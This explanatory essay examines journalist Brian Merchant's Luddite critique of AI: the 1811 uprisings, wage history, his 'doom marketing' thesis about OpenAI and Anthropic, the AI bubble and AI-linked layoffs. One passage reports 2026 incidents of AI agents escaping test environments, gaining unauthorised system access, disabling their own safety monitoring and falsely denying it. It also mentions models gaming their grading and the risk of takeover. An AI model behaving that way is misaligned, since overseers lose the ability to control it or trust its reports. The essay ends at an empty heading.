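# Brian Merchant's Luddite critique of artificial intelligence

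## Who Brian Merchant is and what he means by "Luddite"

Brian Merchant is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and other technology from the perspective of the people who work with it or lose work to it. He is best known for *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s to defend their wages, trades and way of life. He calls himself a Luddite and argues that promises of all-powerful AI and warnings of AI catastrophe both help companies sell automation, and that the harm to workers comes from managers' decisions. Both arguments draw on his reading of what happened to the cloth trades in the Luddites' time.

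Merchant was enthusiastic about technology before he became a critic of it. In *Why we should all be Luddites* (2023), an essay for the Washington Post, he recalls loving the web as a teenager in the 1990s and later test-driving the first Tesla Roadster as a reporter. By the 2010s, stories of gruelling Amazon warehouses and suicides at an iPhone factory had worn down that enthusiasm. Over a long weekend in 2014, he came across an academic study of the Luddites that he calls a revelation.

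His work as a journalist had been moving in the same direction. He was a senior editor at Motherboard, the technology site of the media company Vice, and co-founded Terraform, Vice's outlet for speculative fiction. At Gizmodo, another technology site, he started Automaton, an investigation of AI and work. This account of his career comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry; he wrote a report for the institute in 2024. His first book, *The One Device* (2017), is a history of the iPhone that covers the miners who dig its metals and the factory workers who assemble it, as well as Apple's designers. The Los Angeles Times made him its technology columnist in 2023 and laid him off in January 2024. Since then he has published mainly in a newsletter, also called *Blood in the Machine*.

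### The uprising

The book follows a few people through the years around 1811, including the poet Lord Byron, who spoke up for the workers, and Robert Blincoe, an orphan who worked in a cotton factory from the age of seven. Its central figure is George Mellor, a young Yorkshire cropper. Croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface, the nap, with hand shears. The story also covers the stocking-makers around Nottingham, who knitted on frames, and the cotton weavers of Lancashire.

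Most of these people worked at home or in small shops. In *Blood in the Machine*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his book, Merchant said they usually worked about 30 hours a week, with breaks for a walk in the garden. His description is rosy, but it has some basis. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, repeat an estimate that cotton weavers in the "golden age" of about 1780 to 1800 worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. They also explain that this golden age came about because spinning machines had made yarn cheap, which increased demand for weavers. That fits less well with Merchant's picture of a way of life two centuries old.

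The machines the Luddites hated were mostly modest. The wide frame knitted broad pieces of fabric, which less skilled workers could stitch into stockings that soon came apart at the seam. The gig mill raised the nap on woollen cloth and the shearing frame cut it, and these two tasks made up the finishers' whole trade. Only the power loom, driven by water or steam, did something many people had thought impossible.

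The cloth workers appealed to Parliament before they began breaking machines. In Bateman and Merchant (2026), *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a podcast conversation, Merchant lists what they wanted: a minimum wage, a ban on paying workers in goods instead of money, enforcement of the laws on quality and on the seven-year apprenticeship, and a tax on machine-made cloth to support the workers it displaced. The historian Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, confirms that Parliament refused them, at a time when unions were illegal. In 1809 it repealed the statute that stopped woollen masters from hiring people who had served no apprenticeship, and a mass petition with supposedly more than 130,000 signatures failed.

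The first protests were restrained. In February and early March 1811, knitters at Arnold, outside Nottingham, took the jack-wires out of the frames and left them in local churches, to be held until they got fair prices. When that failed, a crowd went back on 11 March and destroyed some 60 frames. More raids followed in the autumn, now with threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly smashed his own frame. Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, told NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) that the movement had no leader.

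Merchant emphasizes that the raiders spared some machines, and Griffin describes one such raid. On 10 November 1811 a group broke into the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell, after the defenders had shot one of them dead, and destroyed every wide frame but left the standard frames alone. Within weeks, however, Griffin reports that Luddites were also breaking standard frames that hosiers ran at reduced wages or that women worked. Merchant's statement on the podcast that they smashed only the automating machines is therefore too simple. The attacks on standard frames partly support his case, since they show that wages were the issue even where the machine was old, but they are also awkward for him because part of the grievance was against cheaper female labour.

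By early 1812 the movement had reached Yorkshire and Lancashire. On 12 April soldiers inside William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds fought off an attack in which two Luddites died. Mellor and a few others then ambushed and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. By Merchant's own account, the movement lost much of its public support because of the killing.

By then the government had sent in the army. The New Republic's *Neo-Luddism's Tech Skepticism* cites the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who held that at one time more soldiers were fighting the Luddites than Napoleon's forces in Spain. Parliament also made frame-breaking punishable by death, where the maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony.

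The trials at York ended the Yorkshire rising, but Merchant's account of them needs correcting. He said on the podcast that the court put to death everyone it tried for machine-breaking alone. The official record, *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* (2007 reprint), covers sixty-four accused between 2 and 12 January 1813. According to *1813*, an entry in the online calendar of executions Executed Today, Mellor and two others stood trial for Horsfall's murder on 6 January and were hanged that Friday. The entry counts fourteen more hangings on 16 January, most of them for the attack on Rawfolds, which brings the total to seventeen. Some of the other accused had broken nothing. The judge's sentencing speech, reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *12th January 1813* (2013), names men whose crime was administering an unlawful oath.

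### What the word means to him

In common use, a Luddite is someone who fears or dislikes new technology, or is bad at using it. Merchant traces that meaning to the prosecutors at York, who told the court that Mellor had led others into a delusion about machinery, and he thinks business has found it useful ever since. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites*, for example, Microsoft's lawyer in the company's 1998 antitrust case spoke of reactionaries who smashed machines "to arrest the march of progress". In 2026 the investor David Friedberg, an adviser to the White House, called the idea that AI will destroy jobs Luddite.

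Merchant's definition is narrower. "The real Luddites are anti-technology being used to exploit people," he told NPR. He described it to the magazine editor Nathan Robinson (2024), in *Why You Should Be a Luddite*, as "questioning who machinery serves", and added a second test, whether people have had any say before a technology changes their lives. A technology can pass the first test and fail the second. Merchant is happy with the translation app that lets him order ramen in Japan, though nobody voted on it, because a tourist on a week's holiday would never have hired an interpreter. He objects when the app takes income from people who already do the work. In practice, then, he judges a technology mainly by whether it exploits people.

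This differs from fear of technology. The Luddites ran complicated machines for a living and sometimes wanted new ones. Robinson cites a device from the book that workers liked but employers did not, which would have proved the quality of a piece of cloth by counting its threads. Merchant does not want technical change to stop, either. He can imagine a ride-hailing app owned by its drivers, or a generative AI (a system that produces content such as text and images on request) whose makers had asked artists for their work and paid for it. But he is open to refusing some technologies outright, and wonders whether facial recognition is simply "toxic".

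Griffin's survey of the scholarship supports the core of Merchant's account: English machine-breakers tended to object to what machines did to work and social relations, and seldom to innovation itself. But Merchant presents the Luddites as more modern than some historians do, calling mill owners "tech titans" and likening the Luddites to Occupy Wall Street. Griffin cites Matthew Roberts, who sees the East Midlands rising as one of the last episodes of an older, largely rural style of protest, and Binfield, who found the usual appeals to custom and a restored social order in the letters. The subtitle of Katrina Gulliver's Wall Street Journal review, as listed in WordDisk's *Brian Merchant*, says the Luddites rose "to defend the old ways". That is fair, but the old ways included legal protections that employers were ignoring, and workers could defend those without fearing machines.

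Accelerationism, the view that people should develop technology as fast as they can, is the opposite of Merchant's position. Its best-known statement is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). In it, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describes markets and technology as a machine that has lifted living standards for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. He also argues that technology raises wages, because it raises productivity and markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity.

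Merchant answered in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. He said the ideology is about 200 years old and that the real Luddites were protesting against technology as a form of control, which pushed them into factories and made them compete for ever lower wages. People today, he said, mostly want more say in how technologies like Google affect them, not for Google to disappear. This is a fair reply to the insult, but it does not rebut the economic claim.

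### The comparison with AI

Merchant's case for bringing the Luddites into an argument about AI rests on three premises, and they are not equally strong.

Merchant starts from the premise that owners choose how machines are used. He told Robinson, "A robot is not coming for your job, management is." Factory owners in the 1800s used machines more to replace skilled workers with cheaper ones than to do without workers, and he sees media companies, call centres and film studios using AI in much the same way. He also sees a similarity in the legal arguments, since a mill owner claimed that apprenticeship law did not cover his mill, and a ride-hailing company claims to be a software firm, not a taxi business. But Merchant says in the same interview that once one big factory is running, everybody else has to compete with it on price. An owner in that position has little real choice. It would be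 more accurate to say that the choice lies with whoever writes the rules for all the owners, and the Luddites seem to have understood this when they went to Parliament first.

Jon Bateman, who hosted Merchant on the 2026 podcast, asked whether the real conflict is between workers and consumers, who like cheap translation and cheap cloth. Merchant called that the million-dollar question and said he had no answer, though he doubts that prices mean much while venture capital pays for AI companies' losses.

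The premise that the gains go first to the owners has the best historical support, at least for cotton. Acemoglu and Johnson put a hand-loom weaver's weekly earnings at 240 old pence in 1806 and 99 in 1820. Pay in the cotton factories stayed near 120 pence throughout, while productivity in the industry rose remarkably and many employers did well.

The third premise, that workers without a vote resist by other means, fits 1811 exactly, since fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832. It fits the present loosely, since most of the workers Merchant writes about can vote and may join a union, and he says himself that nobody needs hammers yet. He means that they get no vote on the technology in their own workplace. Gavin Mueller, a critic to Merchant's left who has written his own book on machine-breaking, thinks Merchant gives up machine-breaking too easily. In a New York Times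 review, reprinted in Business Standard as *The Luddites of Big Tech*, Mueller complained that Merchant turns the Luddites into early trade-union reformers. He wrote that escaping the future the technology billionaires have planned "might require a few hammers".

### Whether later generations were better off

Economists usually reply that the Luddites lost, the machines spread, and the Luddites' descendants became far richer than any hand-loom weaver. If the Luddites had won, these economists argue, everyone now alive might be poorer.

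Everyone in the debate accepts the long-run gain, but they disagree about how long it took and why it came. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who has called technology "the lever of riches", wrote with two colleagues in 2015 that wages eventually rose to reflect higher productivity, but that by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime. Acemoglu and Johnson, who quote that passage, find that real wages for hand-loom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820, that wages across the economy were roughly flat until at least the 1820s, and that prosperity became widely shared only after about 1850. According to testimony to Parliament in 1835, a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of provisions around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Even a more optimistic estimate that Acemoglu and Johnson cite, based on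 farm wages, has real pay rising by only 8 to 13 per cent between 1770 and 1833.

The power loom's share in the weavers' ruin is less certain than Merchant's story implies. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, against some 212,000 hand-loom weavers. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were falling soon after 1800, when almost all cotton weaving was still done by hand. The trade was easy to enter, and the number of weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. War and trade embargoes also hurt sales. Crowding and bad trade must explain a good part of the early fall in wages, though the power loom then kept them from recovering. Merchant partly concedes this when he says that the long shadow of the looms angered people more than the few in operation did. These figures also cover only cotton weavers, not the stocking-makers and croppers who began the rising in Nottinghamshire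 and Yorkshire.

Acemoglu and Johnson are more useful on the theory, because they show where Andreessen's argument goes wrong. What new machinery reliably raises is *average* productivity, output divided by the number of workers. Wages depend on *marginal* productivity, the value that one more worker adds. In the simplest textbook model the two move together, because the wage is a fixed share of output per worker:

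wage = labour's share × output per worker

Automation can shrink labour's share of output. If output per worker rises from 100 to 120 while labour's share drops from 60 to 45 per cent, the wage falls from 60 to 54. This does not always happen. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, but weaving soon absorbed most of the spinners who lost their work. On this account, machines help workers when they create new tasks or enough demand for labour elsewhere, and when workers have the power to claim a share of the gains, but neither condition held for British weavers after 1800.

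Merchant replied to the prosperity argument in April 2023, in a conversation with Justin Hendrix (2023), *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*. He grants that it is true "in some regards". But he says that machines crushed unprotected child labourers for decades first, and that the factory changed work for good: even someone who works from home today answers to a manager, who answers to another. The evidence on wages supports him on the delay. It cannot settle much about the factory, because the loss he describes is one of independence, which was a real loss to the people concerned. The historian David Landes described hand-loom weavers as "unwilling to trade their independence for the better-paid discipline of the sheds", though Acemoglu and Johnson add that for a long time there were few places in the sheds.

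These hardships don't fully answer the objection, because a defender of the machines can admit them all and still ask whether the grandchildren would have been as rich without the machines. Merchant therefore also has to claim that Britain could have had most of the gains with much less of the harm. In *we should all be luddites now*, a friendly review, the political scientist Dave Karpf suspects that it could, and doubts that industry ever needed child labour. Merchant imagines workshops where workers control the machinery, with less mass production but enough cloth. Bateman found that hard to picture, given how productive factories were, and asked for a historical example. Merchant pointed to the unionised American car plants of sixty or seventy years ago, where workers on automated lines could afford houses and had good pensions. Those plants are a good precedent for sharing the money,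 but they were still factories with bosses, so they are a poor one for the independence that the Luddites were trying to keep.

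## How hype and doom help to sell AI

The mill owners in Merchant's history bought machines partly because their competitors had them. He thinks the same pressure leads companies to buy AI, and that AI companies add to it when they talk about how dangerous their products could become. He calls this doom marketing, which means using warnings of catastrophe to convince investors, customers and governments that a technology is powerful.

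### The 2023 column

Merchant set out the argument in his Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that started the boom in generative AI. Elon Musk and hundreds of researchers had just signed an open letter urging a pause in AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology. Merchant asked why an executive would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him.

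Merchant argues that a few consumers might pay to streamline their day, but the main customers for labour-saving software and robots have always been managers, and he expected OpenAI to depend on contracts with large companies. Managers, he says, often buy because they are afraid of falling behind. He draws on the historian David Noble, who found that this fear largely drove the wave of factory and office automation in the 1970s and 1980s. Managers who believed that competitors were sure to adopt a machine wanted it too, whether or not it was much use. To such buyers, a frightening product looks powerful, so a company loses nothing by advertising "the fearsome power that your service promises". Merchant adds that talk of catastrophe hides more immediate harms, such as biased results, misinformation, and the falling value of work by copywriters, coders and artists.

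His best example is a working paper that OpenAI wrote with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. It estimated that about 19 per cent of jobs would have at least half their tasks "exposed" to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Journalists reported this as a warning, but a manager could read it as a list of possible savings. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which quotes the column, gives an older example of the same effect. Joseph Bernstein argued that alarm about Facebook's supposed power to swing the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election "supports Facebook's sales pitch", because advertisers want to buy from a company with that influence.

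Merchant was eventually right about OpenAI's customers, though it took longer than he expected. He called the business case for monthly subscriptions "highly unproven", but they still brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (Zhang, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's president said that November that most revenue came from enterprise customers, the companies and public bodies that buy AI for a whole organisation.

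The column is weakest where it argues that fear of AI leads managers to buy it. Noble studied industrial machinery, and Merchant names no manager who bought AI because of a warning about it. He also treats the open letter as part of the same publicity, although its signatories were asking for a pause, which would have been unlikely to help OpenAI's sales.

### When OpenAI talked about AGI

Merchant looks for firmer evidence in *AI Generated Business* (2024), his report for the AI Now Institute. It opens with a 2019 interview in which Altman admitted that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. He had told investors that the company would first build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman said he meant it. Merchant concludes that OpenAI used the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in place of a business plan,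 and he goes through the company's announcements to see when it did so.

| Date | OpenAI's announcement | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | A charter making safe AGI its mission | Musk, its main early donor, had left in February |
| February 2019 | A text model that it held back as too dangerous to release | It set up a profit-making company a month later |
| July 2019 | A $1 billion partnership with Microsoft to build "beneficial AGI" | It needed billions of dollars for computing |
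| January 2023 | A $10 billion partnership with Microsoft, with no mention of AGI | ChatGPT was growing very fast |
| July 2024 | A five-level scale, from chatbots up to AI that can do the work of an organisation | Investors and business customers were doubting the returns |

The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Merchant considers this definition itself a sales pitch, since it describes what an employer would buy to cut labour costs. He compares AGI to the fully automated factory, an ideal that owners have pursued since the industrial revolution and that attracts money whether or not anyone can build it.

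The timeline is suggestive, but the method has serious limits. Merchant studies one company in detail and picks his events knowing which ones came before a deal. He writes that OpenAI published its charter "just before" it announced its conversion to a profit-making company, but the two were eleven months apart. OpenAI also announced the largest deal on his list without mentioning AGI. He suggests that ChatGPT was then still on the rise, and notes that two months later, when growth may have been slowing, researchers published a paper on "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's newest model. He could be right, but if OpenAI talks about AGI when it needs money or wants to draw attention away from a scandal, and keeps quiet when business is good, almost any date can be made to fit. A better test would count every use of the term since 2015 and check whether it became more common before fundraising than in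 other months.

OpenAI's talk of AGI when raising money also has an innocent explanation. Its leaders say they realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. People who believed that would naturally mention AGI when they asked for the money.

Most of these announcements are also promises, with little doom in them. In July 2019 OpenAI described a system that would combine the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach and help with climate change and health care. The clearest example of danger serving as publicity is OpenAI's text model of February 2019, which by Merchant's account attracted more interest than anything OpenAI had done since its founding. The report therefore gives stronger evidence that hype raises money than that fear does.

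Merchant interprets the crisis on OpenAI's board in the same way. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board took him back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. For Merchant this completed OpenAI's change from a charity free of the profit motive into an ordinary company, with a board "purged of safety experts in favor of Larry Summers", a former US treasury secretary. The outcome supports his view of who held power at OpenAI. But the directors were willing to risk a hugely valuable company, which is hard to explain if everyone at the top saw the mission as advertising.

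### Selling with fear and being wrong about it

An accusation of doom marketing can mean that executives issue warnings in order to sell AI, that the warnings help sales whatever the motive, or that the danger is not real. Merchant's evidence bears very differently on these three claims.

In 2023 Merchant came close to calling Altman a fraud. He wrote of a "conflicted genius schtick" and argued that nobody who was truly worried would attach the technology to a search engine open to billions of people. Altman answered that OpenAI should release its systems early so that it could make its mistakes while the stakes were low. By 2024 Merchant had become more careful. He writes that many people at OpenAI clearly believe in the risks, but that whether they do is "immaterial" because the risks serve marketing purposes either way.

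This version is stronger because Merchant doesn't need to know what anyone really thinks. But it doesn't show whether the danger is real. A firm that builds flood barriers profits from flood warnings, and those warnings may still be right.

The evidence on motive is thin, partly because the fear is older than the products. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before OpenAI was launched and more than seven years before ChatGPT. Merchant replies that Google dominated AI at the time, that Musk had tried to stop it from buying the AI company DeepMind, and that alarm about AI in the wrong hands suited anyone who wanted to start a rival. Altman's email to Musk in May 2015 fits that reading. He doubted that anyone could stop AI, and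 thought it would be good if "someone other than Google" developed it first. Merchant's timeline includes an earlier example. In 2012 DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, told Musk about the risks of AI, and Musk put $5 million into the company.

By late 2026 there was some evidence on whether warnings help sell AI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes the Claude models, has warned about its own technology for years. In November it raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Warnings clearly don't scare off investors, but it is less clear that they attract customers. OpenAI's sales stopped growing that same autumn, amid the same alarm about AI. Insiders mainly blamed the disappointing debut of its GPT-6.2 model, according to Landymore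 (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, which suggests that enterprise customers care a good deal about whether the product works.

Nothing in the column or the report shows that the danger is unreal.

### People who share the fear and attack the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Coxon denied that this was a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press, in the post that Merchant (2026) reproduces in *AI may "kill all humans," industry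 leaders say*. If he is right, the companies have been understating their own staff's fears, which is the opposite of doom marketing.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), a sceptic's account of the episode, reports that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Telling customers that the company has no plan would be an odd way to advertise its products.

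Other people who fear catastrophe want to shut the business down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, call for an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. They have a book to sell, but they don't sell AI. The magazine Arc gives Yudkowsky's odds of doom as 99.5 per cent and Soares's as "above 95 percent".

Soares also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, organised and published the day before Anthropic's flotation. Its signatories, more than 1,000 by late November, accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it races to build AI that could escape human control. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the company's conduct reckless. Not every signatory expects a catastrophe, since the list includes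 Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist. But Soares and the Center agree with Merchant that Anthropic sells itself with talk of safety, and they still think the danger is real, so Merchant can be right about the marketing and still be wrong about the risk.

The American left has split over this. Richard Seymour restated Merchant's case in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), arguing that insiders who predict extinction are really saying their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Two days earlier, Futrelle had told readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026).

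### Merchant's answer after Coxon

Merchant published *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* on 12 September 2026, in a week when friends who rarely discussed AI were asking him whether it would kill them all. His answer was no. He writes that AI companies have allowed their systems to hack other firms, given the government automatically generated kill lists, and sold software meant to replace workers. In his view, the systems did these things "because people have programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". He argues that we should worry about the people and corporations who profit from AI, and that the public can stop them.

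He also thinks the extinction scare may help the movement against big tech. When executives warned of doom in 2023, people could dismiss them as eccentrics, but by 2026 the companies were far richer and the public had seen more of what they do. This partly reverses his 2023 column, in which he argued that the same fear distracted people from real harms. The new view has some support, since Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development. But the movement did not depend on the scare, because opinion had turned against data centres by March, as Fortune (2026) notes in an article on why Coxon's post spread. Merchant soon sounded less hopeful. On 24 September, he wrote in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) that the story was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

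In claiming that people direct these systems, Merchant confuses responsibility with control. The companies are responsible for what their AI does, and he is right not to let them blame the machine, but they do not always control what it does. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) by mid-October. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that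 it had no satisfying explanation.

Nobody told the agents to do that. These cases fall far short of extinction, and Merchant's denial could still prove correct as a forecast, but they weaken the reason he gives for it.

Merchant describes a feared future in which AI becomes "sentient or semi-sentient" and turns on humanity. But the risk that worries Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, does not require sentience. Training rewards models for high scores, so they may learn to exploit the grading instead of helping people, and more capable models could do so in ways that people cannot stop. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano may well be wrong, and an expert's alarm is not proof. But Merchant's point that people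 are in charge of AI does not address the worry that they could lose control of it, and his flat "will not" is more confident than his argument allows.

The day after his essay appeared, Merchant asked, while introducing a conversation with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, why companies that believe in even a small chance of extinction keep building AI. His own report contains one answer in Altman's 2015 email. Someone who thinks AI is coming anyway can be sincerely afraid of it and still want to build it first. That reasoning is convenient for whoever gets to build it, and Coxon complains that everyone in the race is using it.

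### The bubble

Merchant has long argued that AI is a speculative bubble, in which stories about all-powerful AI bring in more money than the products can earn. In 2024 he cited David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who calculated that the industry would need $600 billion in annual revenue to justify the rate of investment at the time. OpenAI, the biggest company in the field, was taking in $3.4 billion a year.

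Merchant returned to the subject in a 2025 WIRED article, *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All*, which applies a test from Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, two scholars of past technology bubbles. They look for uncertainty about how a technology will make money, companies whose whole value depends on it, inexperienced investors, and a compelling story about the future. Goldfarb gave AI the maximum score of eight. The last criterion connects the bubble to Merchant's argument about hype, because the promise of a machine that does everybody's job is an especially compelling story.

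OpenAI's revenue has since grown, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). By the end of November 2026 its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly fifteen times the figure Merchant had used. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Multiplied by four, that is $68 billion a year. The two companies' combined rate of roughly $118 billion a year was about a fifth of what Cahn said the whole industry needed, an estimate he based on 2024 investment levels.

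Costs have grown too. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion by one account and $13.5 billion by another, and Huxiu reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80 per cent more than it had planned. Zhang puts its binding commitments to buy computing power at about $665 billion up to 2030. Spread evenly, that is around $150 billion a year, three times its present revenue. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that revenue had not grown for two months. Anthropic has run a leaner business, but it disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

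The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Yet two weeks later investors bought Anthropic's shares at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so if this is a bubble, it has not burst.

Merchant was wrong about demand. In 2024 he could easily imagine "a mass dismissal of the technology among corporate firms" once their trials ran out, but those firms became the industry's best customers. His financial argument has held up better, because both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn and can keep those promises only if revenue keeps growing very fast. A crash would not show that AI is useless. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare AI to radio and aviation, which people kept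 using after the shares collapsed in the years following 1929.

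## Whether AI or management is killing jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He said he was speaking up because companies making the technology had a duty to be honest about what was coming (Fortune, 2025).

Merchant replied within days, in a newsletter post called *The "AI jobs apocalypse" is for the bosses*. He thought the forecast showed employers what they could do with Amodei's product and gave them a "permission structure", a story that makes a decision acceptable when it would otherwise need defending. An executive who dismisses a fifth of the staff to save money has to justify it, but if everyone has heard that AI is about to abolish those jobs anyway, the executive seems to be adapting to something nobody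 controls.

Merchant had given his own account earlier that month in *The AI jobs crisis is here, now*. By "AI jobs crisis" he means a series of decisions by managers who want to cut labour costs and tighten their control, and who use AI to do it or cite AI as the reason. The crisis includes the degradation of work (lower pay, less skill or less control in a job that still exists) as well as layoffs. This definition is so broad that almost any cut by an employer who mentions AI fits it, whether or not the software does the work. His examples are therefore informative only if one asks what the AI actually did in each.

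### What AI did at four employers

Business Insider, an American news site, cut 21 per cent of its staff the day after Axios published Amodei's forecast. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told employees in a memo that the company was going "all-in on AI" and that more than 70 per cent of them already used a business version of ChatGPT. But she also wrote that the site was leaving most of its shopping-recommendation business and had to withstand "extreme traffic drops outside of our control". She did not say that AI had taken over anyone's reporting.

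Those journalists may have lost their jobs to AI in another way. Google now answers many searches with an AI summary, so fewer people click through to news sites. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Business Insider's traffic from search had fallen by 55 per cent in three years, though Google introduced the summaries only in the last of those years. To the extent that the summaries caused the job losses, Google made the decision that mattered, and Business Insider's managers had little say in it.

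Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a better example of AI doing the work. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling as many customer enquiries as 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of the service, and Klarna began recruiting people again. The 700 was Klarna's estimate of a workload, much of which outside contractors had handled. Klarna kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it put the assistant's workload at 853 agents. The AI/Labor Report (2026), a newsletter and podcast, therefore overstates both the job losses and the rehiring when it says that Klarna fired 700 people and then rehired them all.

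AI also replaced people at Duolingo, the language-learning app company, but they were contractors. Merchant spoke to a former contractor and reported that the company had cut about a tenth of its contract workforce at the end of 2023 and made more cuts in October 2024, starting with translators and then writers. In April 2025 the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that Duolingo would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. He told employees he would rather accept "occasional small hits on quality" than move slowly, according to Merritt, writing for Morning Brew. After a backlash he insisted that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee. Fortune (2025), which reported his defence, also cites MIT research that found AI was mainly displacing offshore and outsourced work. Von Ahn's claim and the MIT finding can both be true, and they help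 explain why such losses are hard to see in a company's headcount.

Merchant's fourth example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk led in the US government in 2025. Officials spoke of an "AI-first" strategy while tens of thousands of civil servants lost their jobs and about 154,000 took an offer to resign with pay. AI did not take over their work, and it was more clearly a pretext here than in his other three examples. DOGE did use AI to help choose what to cut, and ProPublica found that year that a tool for selecting veterans' department contracts to cancel had misread some $35,000 agreements as worth $34 million.

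Since then, company bosses have become more open about cutting staff. Eric Vaughan, who runs the software company IgniteTech, laid off 80 per cent of his staff and told Fortune he would do it again. He cut them because they were not adopting AI fast enough, not because it had replaced them. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey cut 4,000 jobs at the payments company Block and attributed the cuts to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that AI had improved Block's operations, but that a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries found no major effect from AI on their firms so far.

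Even the accelerationist Marc Andreessen agrees with Merchant that AI often isn't the cause of layoffs. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Andreessen called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs at companies that were badly overstaffed. He thinks the cuts are overdue, though, while Merchant thinks they are an abuse.

### The testimonies

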